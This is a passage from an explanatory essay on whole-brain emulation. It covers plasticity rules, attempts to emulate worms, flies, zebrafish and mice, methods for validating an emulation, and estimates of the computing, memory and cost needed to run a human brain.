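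Kording and colleagues want to turn such findings into a general tool they call a compiler. It would take images with molecular labels and produce the numbers that a simulation needs, with a range of uncertainty for each. To train it, researchers would record from living tissue while stimulating it or giving it drugs, then fix, label and image the same tissue. They would need recordings from enough examples of each kind of neuron and synapse, but not from a whole brain. That probably means hundreds of classes of synapse, each under several conditions, and no such dataset exists.

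The compiler may also run into limits that more data would not remove. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, and a receptor can be present without working normally. Current antibodies may miss the small chemical changes that switch proteins on and off. A fixed brain doesn't show which neuromodulators were acting at a given moment, so the compiler would have to give different values for different states. Nobody knows whether small errors in trillions of synapses would cancel out or accumulate.

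Other shortcuts need fewer measurements but more assumptions. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) filled in the missing values by training the model on a visual task, which works only if researchers know what the circuit is for. *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) describes a way for a language model to infer what some fly neurons do from the connectome and published accounts of other neurons. This could help biologists choose experiments, but a description such as "detects motion" doesn't provide the numbers that a model's equations need.

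### Learning depends on slow chemistry

Davidad's argument from speed is convincing for anything a person does in a second or two, but, as several commenters objected, most of what people value in a mind takes longer. One pointed to the nematode worm, which resets the temperature it avoids by changing the signalling inside a neuron. That change takes several hours and requires the cell to make new proteins.

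A defender could reply that slow processes matter only because they set the values that fast processes use. The number of receptors at a synapse may depend on years of gene activity, but a scan only has to record the number. This reply works reasonably well for old memories. Patients keep their long-term memories after surgeons cool their brains until electrical activity stops, so those memories must be stored in something more stable than ongoing activity. In animal experiments, blocking protein synthesis during or soon after training disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later leaves recall intact.

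In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths rather than molecular details. However, *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure*, a study of sea slug neurons discussed in a commentary by Trettenbrein (2015), questions whether synapses are the basis of memory at all. If they are not, a scan of synapses alone could miss some of what a person knows.

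A snapshot of the values is not enough for an emulation to form new memories, because it does not show how the values will change. One commenter imagined uploading a mathematics olympiad medallist, without any plasticity, on the way into the exam. The upload might do well, since most of the learning had happened in the months before, but it could not master a new field. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process known so far "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". Such uploads are usually compared to the patient H.M., who could not form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery. An emulation without plasticity would be more impaired than H.M., who could still learn new motor skills.

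So the argument from speed supports leaving gene regulation out of a frozen emulation, but not out of an upload that is supposed to go on living.

Neuroscientists know much less about update rules than about forward dynamics. Under the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a different rule in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Under this rule, a single long electrical event in a dendrite can strengthen synapses that were active within seconds before or after it. To build a working model, researchers would need to know which rule applies where, and in what chemical conditions.

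Much of the evidence also comes from brain slices stimulated in precisely repeated patterns. Activity in a living brain is far more variable, and *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* says it is unclear whether the findings apply there. Work in living animals so far makes the rules look more complicated. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* reports that fear training in mice rearranged inhibitory synapses on dendrites but stabilised those at the start of the axon. According to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, dendrites can also become easier to excite through local protein synthesis and changes in their ion channels. An update rule that changed only synaptic strength would miss this change in excitability.

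### What the wrong rules would do to a person

Small chemical changes can noticeably alter how people learn and feel. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation, partly by affecting protein synthesis. Researchers have linked differences in thinking style to a gene variant that changes one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, though any such effect is small. By contrast, some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery.

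This suggests that forward dynamics are fairly robust but update rules are delicate. An upload with slightly wrong update rules might seem normal on its first day, remember its family and hold a sensible conversation. After a year, it might learn differently, handle its emotions differently and have a different personality, as someone might after a year on a strong drug.

The inference is plausible, but the evidence doesn't clearly support it. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition at synapses within milliseconds, so their effect on memory starts in the forward dynamics. Most people who take antidepressants remain recognisably themselves, so a modest error need not be disastrous.

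On the other hand, a drug acts on a brain whose other controls still work. Many models of learning strengthen the synapses between neurons that are active together. This makes the neurons more active together, which strengthens the synapses further, so modellers have to add stabilising terms to stop the runaway growth. If those terms were wrong, an emulation could drift into states that no living brain can reach. Such errors would also be slow to find, because detecting a fault that appears after a year of experience requires simulating that year.

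### The cost of finding the rules

To find the update rules, researchers need many records of how a neuron of a given type, in a given state, changed over a given time after receiving certain inputs. Non-invasive recordings from living people are too coarse for this because they average over thousands to millions of neurons, and many different rules would fit the same average. Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they don't show most of the molecules involved. The methods that show these molecules in detail kill the tissue, so researchers can observe each neuron only once.

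A more promising approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells in dishes. Technicians would wait one to three months for the cells to mature, stimulate them in a chosen way, fix them at a chosen moment, and stain and image them. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100. One microscope could make about 17,000 measurements a year at half an hour each.

The alternative is to simulate a small part of a neuron molecule by molecule. Simulating ten seconds of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits, took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many pathways, so a useful simulated measurement might cost between $20,000 and $2 million.

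| Measurements | Cultured neurons | Molecular simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | about $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | about $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | $2 trillion or more |

These are rough estimates, and nobody knows which row is right. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, a million measurements would cover every combination of ten input patterns, ten chemical conditions and ten points in time once for each type. That might be enough if each type follows its own simple rule. If the rule also depends on neighbouring cells or on what happened the day before, even a hundred million could be too few.

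Cultured neurons are clearly better value for money at present, but they don't sleep, receive no hormones from a body and have no natural experience, so rules that hold in a dish may fail in a brain. A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, whereas a fixed cell shows only the end result, so one simulation might be worth 10 to 100 experiments. Better algorithms could also make simulations much cheaper, while cultured neurons will still take months to mature.

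Much of this work would only need to be done once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same rules would work for nearly everyone, though each person would need a separate scan. But the rules probably vary somewhat with a person's genes, and capturing that variation with cultured neurons would mean repeating some of the experiments with cells from many people.

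## What emulations of worms, flies and mice have shown

Researchers don't have to wait for a human scan to find out whether emulation works, because they can try it on small animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues report how much of the wiring and activity researchers have captured in each:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 in the whole body | Complete | About 150 |
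| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged, but proofreading unfinished | 70,000–80,000 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |

Most of these recordings come from calcium imaging, in which a protein inside the neurons glows more brightly when they are active. The glow usually changes too slowly to show single spikes, so even a recording of every neuron would miss some of the activity a model has to reproduce.

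### The worm

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm. In Schons's summary, they argue that biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm, so there is little reason to expect emulations of bigger brains to work.

Part of the answer is that the 1986 diagram didn't contain enough information to build a model. The team spent 15 years tracing it by hand, combining parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, but not how strongly each one acted. Later work found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a composite may not match any actual worm.

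The missing values were also unusually hard to measure. Most worm neurons seem to respond with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes. To record those changes directly, a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, and can then reach only one or a few cells. Calcium imaging covers more neurons, but the worm's brain bends as it crawls, so it is hard to keep track of which neuron is which. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, recorded in 16-minute sessions at fewer than two images per second.

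Much of the worm's signalling also travels outside the wiring between its neurons. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells not connected by a synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

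OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm. The project's overview, *OpenWorm*, describes joining a model of the neurons to a model of the body moving through fluid or gel. The simulated worm could crawl, but signals ran only from neurons to muscles, so the neurons received no feedback from the body. Researchers had measured only a small share of the ion channels, and the modellers inferred the rest from other species.

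The most detailed worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and simulates 14 types of ion channel. It reproduces the zigzag path that a real worm takes towards food.

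This is real progress, but the tests were lenient. The team checked its single-neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons. It then optimised the synaptic properties to reproduce the network's recorded activity, so a good match was partly built in. Even then, the mean squared error in the correlations between neurons was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by nearly 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the team deleted synapses or gap junctions from the model, the simulated worm stopped moving forwards properly, which shows that the model depends on these connections but not that it has the right values for them.

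Other groups have accepted less detail in exchange for broader coverage. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents a simpler model that uses the complete connectome and reproduces crawling forwards and backwards, turning and avoidance. Simeon and colleagues left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. The networks predicted this activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their scaling results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

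A proper attempt to emulate the worm may now be possible. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), the tools for mapping, stimulating and recording neurons already work at the scale of the worm's whole nervous system, but modellers would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals, which nobody has yet done. The history of worm emulation is therefore better evidence of missing measurements than of a flaw in the idea of emulation. But it is also a warning, because these measurements should be harder to make in any other animal.

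### The fruit fly

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, by Shiu and colleagues, describes a whole-brain model that treats every neuron as the same integrate-and-fire unit. Every synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.275 millivolts, depending on the neurotransmitter that software predicted from the images. The team adjusted only this number, choosing it so that strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), at about 80% of its maximum rate.

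With the real wiring, sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated it in only one of 100. The model also made predictions that nobody had built into it. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna makes 78 direct synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, yet the model predicted that this group would barely activate it, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons thought to attract flies would instead suppress feeding.

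The often-quoted accuracy of 91% for this model is the share of 164 experimentally tested predictions that were correct, not the share of the fly's brain activity or behaviour that the model reproduces. Of these predictions, 106 came from a single screen, in which the team used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model got 101 of them (95%) right, which is probably the source of Human Progress's statement that it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But only 14 of the 106 types made the proboscis extend, so predicting no extension every time would have scored 87%. The model correctly identified ten of the 14. Its accuracy on the 58 predictions outside this screen was 84%.

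This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the model covers a small part of what a fly's brain does. Even at the strongest sugar stimulus, only 455 of its neurons fire. The others stay silent because the model, unlike a living brain, has no spontaneous activity. As a result, a neuron that works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron has no effect, which may explain one of the model's wrong predictions. The model also lacks gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and learning.

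Sources disagree about how many neurons the simulated fly brain contains. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400, which news reports round to "more than 125,000". The often-quoted figure of about 140,000 is the number of neurons in the finished map of the same female brain. A third figure, 166,691, comes from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which maps a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

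*Cell* published the male fly map in September 2026. Seven electron microscopes had imaged the tissue over 13 months, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The map includes the nerve cord, which the female brain map lacks and which modellers need because it contains the circuits that move the legs and wings. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives the number of connections as 125 million. According to the preprint, that figure leaves out most of the 312 million contacts that software detected. Only 40% of these have a proofread neuron on both sides, so even the best map of a whole nervous system cannot assign most of its synaptic contacts to a pair of known neurons.

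### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards a slice of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder covered the release in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

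The company claimed much less in its technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The combined system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
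3. Software reads a handful of output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The team had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. The work is therefore divided roughly as follows:

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What the body software supplies |
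|---|---|---|
| Walking | A speed signal from one type of neuron | The gait and every leg movement |
| Turning | A steering signal from two types of neuron | How sharply the body turns, and the steps |
| Grooming | When to start, in response to dust | The strokes of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Whether a taste activates MN9 | The movement of the proboscis |

The brain model helps determine what the fly does and when, while the controllers produce nearly all the visible movement. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But the team set by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron affects the body, so those settings also help determine what the fly does.

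The demonstration uses only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord. It includes a model of the visual system, but Eon calls the activity there somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The simulated fly cannot learn or get hungry. Eon also reports no run with shuffled wiring, the control that made Shiu's original result convincing, so it is hard to say how much of the fly's path to the banana depends on the connectome.

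Realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Other researchers connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until it walked like a fly. Eon's demonstration is useful mainly for testing better brain models and better connections to the body. The company says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

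### Zebrafish larvae and mouse cortex

Researchers can image most of a living zebrafish larva's brain because the larva is transparent. For the ZAPBench dataset, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva roughly once a second for about two hours, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Its head was held still, but it could move its tail. Immer and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the next frames of the recording. The network did best over short intervals, and training it on two other fish first did not help. It contains no simulated neurons or synapses, so it simulates brain activity but does not emulate the brain.

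Models with real fish wiring are smaller. Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. They built a very simple model in which the number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. This suggests that some functions depend mostly on wiring that members of a species share. For uploading, however, the differences between individuals matter more.

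Liu and colleagues built simZFish to reproduce one behaviour, swimming against a current to stay in place. They derived its simplified circuit from recordings instead of a connectome, gave it a body and two camera eyes, and later built it as a robot. The robot used only vision to hold its position in moving water.

According to Januszewski and Jain, their team has released a preliminary dataset that combines brain-wide activity and structure from the same larval fish. It may become the most useful fish data once proofreaders finish correcting the wiring map. Modellers could then build an emulation from a fish's structure and check it against that fish's own activity, which nobody has been able to do for a whole vertebrate brain.

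In mice, researchers can do this only for small pieces of the brain. In the best-known biological model, of the visual cortex, Billeh and colleagues simulated about 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler point neurons. They adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings from living mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. However, a model can match one measure of activity and still be wrong on another. A different group found that its currents at different depths of the cortex did not match those in real mice, and had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to improve the match.

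Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched films. The network predicted how neurons would respond to films it had not seen. The team could also adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. It could be a useful substitute for some experiments, but its internal connections are not those of a mouse brain.

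### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, launched in Switzerland in 2005, aimed to build a digital rodent brain from the bottom up. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could follow within ten years.

Blue Brain's largest recent model covers part of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no connectome to copy, so it placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, used software to connect neurons wherever their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until their density matched that of real tissue. The model's spontaneous activity resembled activity in living animals, and the team reproduced several laboratory experiments in it.

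But the model's wiring is only statistically realistic and does not reproduce that of any particular rat. Statistical rules may also miss specific connections that a circuit needs to function. The team filled gaps in the data with measurements from mice, adult rats and neighbouring brain areas. As with other fitted models, a good match to recorded activity does not show that the model produces that activity in the same way the brain does. These compromises may be acceptable to a neuroscientist interested in the typical properties of cortex, but they would defeat the purpose of uploading.

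The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion in funding over ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project moved towards building shared data and computing services for brain research. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

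Both projects invested in simulation before anyone could collect the data it required. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) still identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### How to tell whether an emulation works

The simplest test is whether a model predicts neural activity that its builders did not use. Failing is informative, but a deep network that models no biological parts can pass, so this test cannot distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A more demanding test is to disturb the brain. If silencing a neuron changes the animal's behaviour, silencing the same neuron in the model should change the model's behaviour in the same way. Shiu's fly model is the only whole-brain model that has undergone many tests of this kind.

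Testing an emulation's behaviour in a body checks whether its parts work together, but the behaviour can be right even when the neural activity behind it is wrong. Cowley and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the courtship of male flies, including how it changed when they silenced each of 23 types of visual neuron. They then recorded from some of the same types in living flies. The model's responses had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real ones, even though the silencing experiments had constrained the model far more than behaviour alone would have.

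Learning is the most important test for an upload, and no whole-brain model has passed it. Given the same training as a real animal, an emulated one would have to improve at a similar rate and forget in a similar way. The closest result is a model of a single circuit. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data, and say it produced the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

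Checking a reconstruction is difficult partly because nobody knows the true values in a real brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, is trying to avoid this problem by generating synthetic brains. Researchers receive artificial scans and recordings of a synthetic brain, try to reconstruct the brain, and find out exactly where they went wrong. Success would show that a method can work in principle, but real tissue may contain mechanisms that the designers left out.

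Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing human emulations at two levels. Tests of network dynamics would compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how neurons synchronise. These tests can expose faults in the software as well as in the modelled biology. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons may fire together when they shouldn't. Behavioural tests would cover memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, along with the person's own memories and professional skills.

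The aim would be for the emulation to match the original person's scores, even low ones. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic too. Testers would therefore need detailed results from the person before the scan, which they will not have for a brain already in storage.

Linssen and Koene say there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. They expect that being uploaded could change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing immediately afterwards, before these changes can obscure faults in the emulation. But an early test would miss errors in the update rules, so testers would have to repeat the tests later and decide whether a changed score came from a bad model or from a normal reaction to being uploaded.

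## The computing power needed to run one human brain

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends mainly on how much detail the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two reference cases. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments governed by Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and gives each synapse a pool of neurotransmitter that drains and refills. The detailed case is the better starting point for an upload because it can represent events in separate dendrites.

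### Counting the operations

Engineers usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The detailed model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it takes 10,000 steps to cover one second of brain time. Each step takes about 8 operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron, which gives:

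- **Synapses:** 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- **Neurons:** 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Simulating a neuron takes over 40 times as much computation as simulating a synapse, but the brain has about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) sold for AI work, can perform about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the emulation needs about 210,000 of them. xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and colleagues described it, would fall slightly short even if it used less precise 16-bit numbers and no chip ever had to wait for data. They suggest the cluster could run the emulation because its theoretical peak is above 10^20 FLOP/s, but H100s reach that speed only on their tensor cores, circuits for multiplying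 dense grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation has to use the ordinary circuits, which would give Colossus about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

### Why memory matters more than raw speed

In practice, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. The model must store the current state of every synapse, and at 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model would take 34,000 of them.

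Moving the data is even harder. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to read those 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second, so the program would need nine million chips. If arranging the data differently cut the traffic tenfold, it would still need 900,000 chips.

Faster processors alone will not solve this problem, because memory has improved much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it was in 2004, with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory.

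### Computing only when a spike arrives

Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of a simulation's time steps pass without a spike at a typical synapse. An event-driven program skips those steps. Between spikes, the synapse's state drifts back towards rest along a known exponential curve, so when the next spike arrives, the program can calculate the current state from the elapsed time.

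Processing each arriving spike takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, the computation per synapse falls from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100 FLOP/s, and the total for all synapses falls to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Neurons are harder to skip because their voltages change continuously. They still require 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is now about 95% of the work. The total therefore falls about 44-fold rather than 800-fold, and by less if neurons fire more often or the chips are slow to pass spikes to one another. About 5,000 H100s could do the remaining arithmetic.

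Event-driven computing also cuts data traffic, but it doesn't reduce the storage needed, because the machine has to keep the strength of every synapse, even one that has been silent for an hour. The number of chips now depends on how much memory the model takes up.

### What it would cost per hour

Zanichelli and colleagues' model has no long-term plasticity, so it describes a frozen emulation. An emulation that learns has to store more about each synapse, such as its recent spikes and calcium level, which roughly doubles the memory to 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers in 16 bits could bring this down to 3.5 petabytes. Pruning the weakest synapses would reduce it further.

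The table shows the resulting hardware in H100-equivalents, meaning units of one H100, at a typical rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Pruning | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

At the middle estimate, running one person at normal speed for a year would cost about $350 million, far more than almost anyone earns.

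Pruning is the hardest step to justify. Many synapses are weak, so a brain might manage without some of them, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Many weak inputs can also add up to a strong one. If much of what a person remembers lies in small differences between synapses, as davidad suspects, pruning would erase some of it.

The top row does not depend on pruning, but the real requirement could still be higher. Keeping the variables for learning at full precision would raise the memory to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. Nobody knows how many variables the update rules need, because the rules themselves are unknown.

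Five compartments per neuron may also be too few. With 100 compartments, neurons alone would require 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even with 16-bit numbers, that would take about 46,000 H100s, more than are needed for memory. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) describes research suggesting that single human neurons perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. The researchers used computer models and AI tools. Their result does not establish how many compartments an emulation needs, but it is a reason to doubt that the simplest neuron models will be enough.

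### The largest simulations so far

Two teams have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though with much simpler neurons. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs to run 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired. The model advanced in steps of a full millisecond and could not learn. As in the estimate above, memory determined how many neurons fitted on each GPU.

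The team based the model on MRI scans of one of its members. MRI cannot show synapses, so the team used the scans to set how likely different regions were to connect, and filled in the individual connections at random. The model was therefore not an upload of that person. After the team tuned it to brain scans of him at rest, its signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. When he rated pictures, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53.

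The largest run, reported in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computers of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It also used integrate-and-fire neurons without plasticity. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the computers' theoretical peak. Communication between processes is part of the reason, because the average message was 357 bytes and network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

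Feng and colleagues also avoided storing most of the synapses. Their program generates each neuron's connections from a random seed whenever it needs them, and gets the same connections every time. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because the model's connections are random. A real person's synapses are shaped by a lifetime of experience, so no short seed can regenerate them, and an upload would have to store them all.

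More detailed models are still far from human scale. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex that modeled 9 million neurons in biophysical detail and ran on 145,728 computers.

### How fast an emulation could run

Uploads running on GPUs are very unlikely to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, though many arguments about uploads assume they would. A spike on one chip can affect a neuron on another, so in the basic design all the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before any of them starts the next. They have 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times.

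If the emulation is divided among 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at ten times human speed is therefore impossible, because each time step would have to finish in 10 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for processing synapses and exchanging spikes.

Even five times human speed is probably optimistic, because the chips also have to fetch data from memory. If pruning has removed half the synapses, neurons fire once a second, and each spike moves 64 bytes at every synapse it reaches, the memory traffic at human speed is about 5.4 petabytes per second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes per second, but programs that read scattered data typically achieve only 10 to 30% of the peak. That would limit the emulation to between one and three times human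 speed.

Adding chips would speed up the emulation, at a higher hourly cost, until fixed delays took up most of each step. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) notes that a GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds to launch a batch of work. One leading simulator launches four batches per step, which limits it to about ten times real time. A modern network link takes about half a microsecond to deliver a message. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, so a single message would take half the step.

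Signal delays in the brain give the chips more time to communicate. In Feng and colleagues' model, a spike takes an average of 76 time steps to reach its target, so the program can send it early and keep computing in the meantime. But the shortest delays are only one step, so those spikes must arrive before the program computes the next step.

### Whether special-purpose hardware would be faster

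Computers can already simulate small networks of neurons faster than real time. Senk and colleagues review a decade of attempts to speed up a standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, which has roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2018 the best computers ran the model more slowly than real time. By 2023 a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for a task, ran it 20 times faster than real time. Senk and colleagues think it is plausible that newer chips could run it 100 times faster than real time.

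BrainScaleS, a system that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, runs about 10,000 times faster than real time, but only a scaled-down version of the model fits on it.

These speeds may not carry over to an upload, because a simulator can pass the benchmark by reproducing the overall statistics of the network's activity. Senk and colleagues report that the measured correlations stay the same if every synapse of a given type has the average strength, so a simulator can pass without storing the differences between individual synapses that an upload has to preserve. Senk and colleagues also expect plasticity to slow the simulations down.

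Size is an even bigger obstacle. A human brain has about 170,000 times as many synapses as the benchmark, so at the same density it would fill about six million FPGA boards. At 10,000 times human speed, a 0.1-millisecond step would last 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only three metres in that time. Signals between distant brain regions could take longer than one step, as they do in a real brain, but the hardware for any neurons that affect each other within a single step would have to be within a few metres.

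Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and computation close together, which avoids much of the data traffic between them. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that Intel's Loihi 2 chips ran a fly brain model 3 to 350 times faster than a conventional simulator, with the largest gains when few neurons were active. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, describes a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array.

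But these systems are still small compared with a human brain. SpiNNaker, a million-processor machine built to run in real time, can simulate about 1% of one, according to *SpiNNaker 2* (Mayr, 2019). Hala Point, a more recent system based on Intel's chips, has 128 billion synapses, so matching the number in a human brain would take about 1,300 such machines.

Special-purpose hardware could probably lift the speed cap of about five times, because that cap comes from the design of GPUs. Running uploads thousands of times faster than people would require a machine with the speed of BrainScaleS and more than 100,000 times the capacity of the standard benchmark, and nobody has built anything close to that.

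### How this compares with earlier estimates

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. About 15 H100s could meet the lowest figure, while the highest would take more than 500 billion copies of the El Capitan supercomputer. The 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s derived above is towards the lower end because it covers the electrical behaviour of neurons but little of their chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", so the range has not narrowed much since 2008.

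The best-known lower estimate is of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, rather than to emulate the brain itself. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be required.

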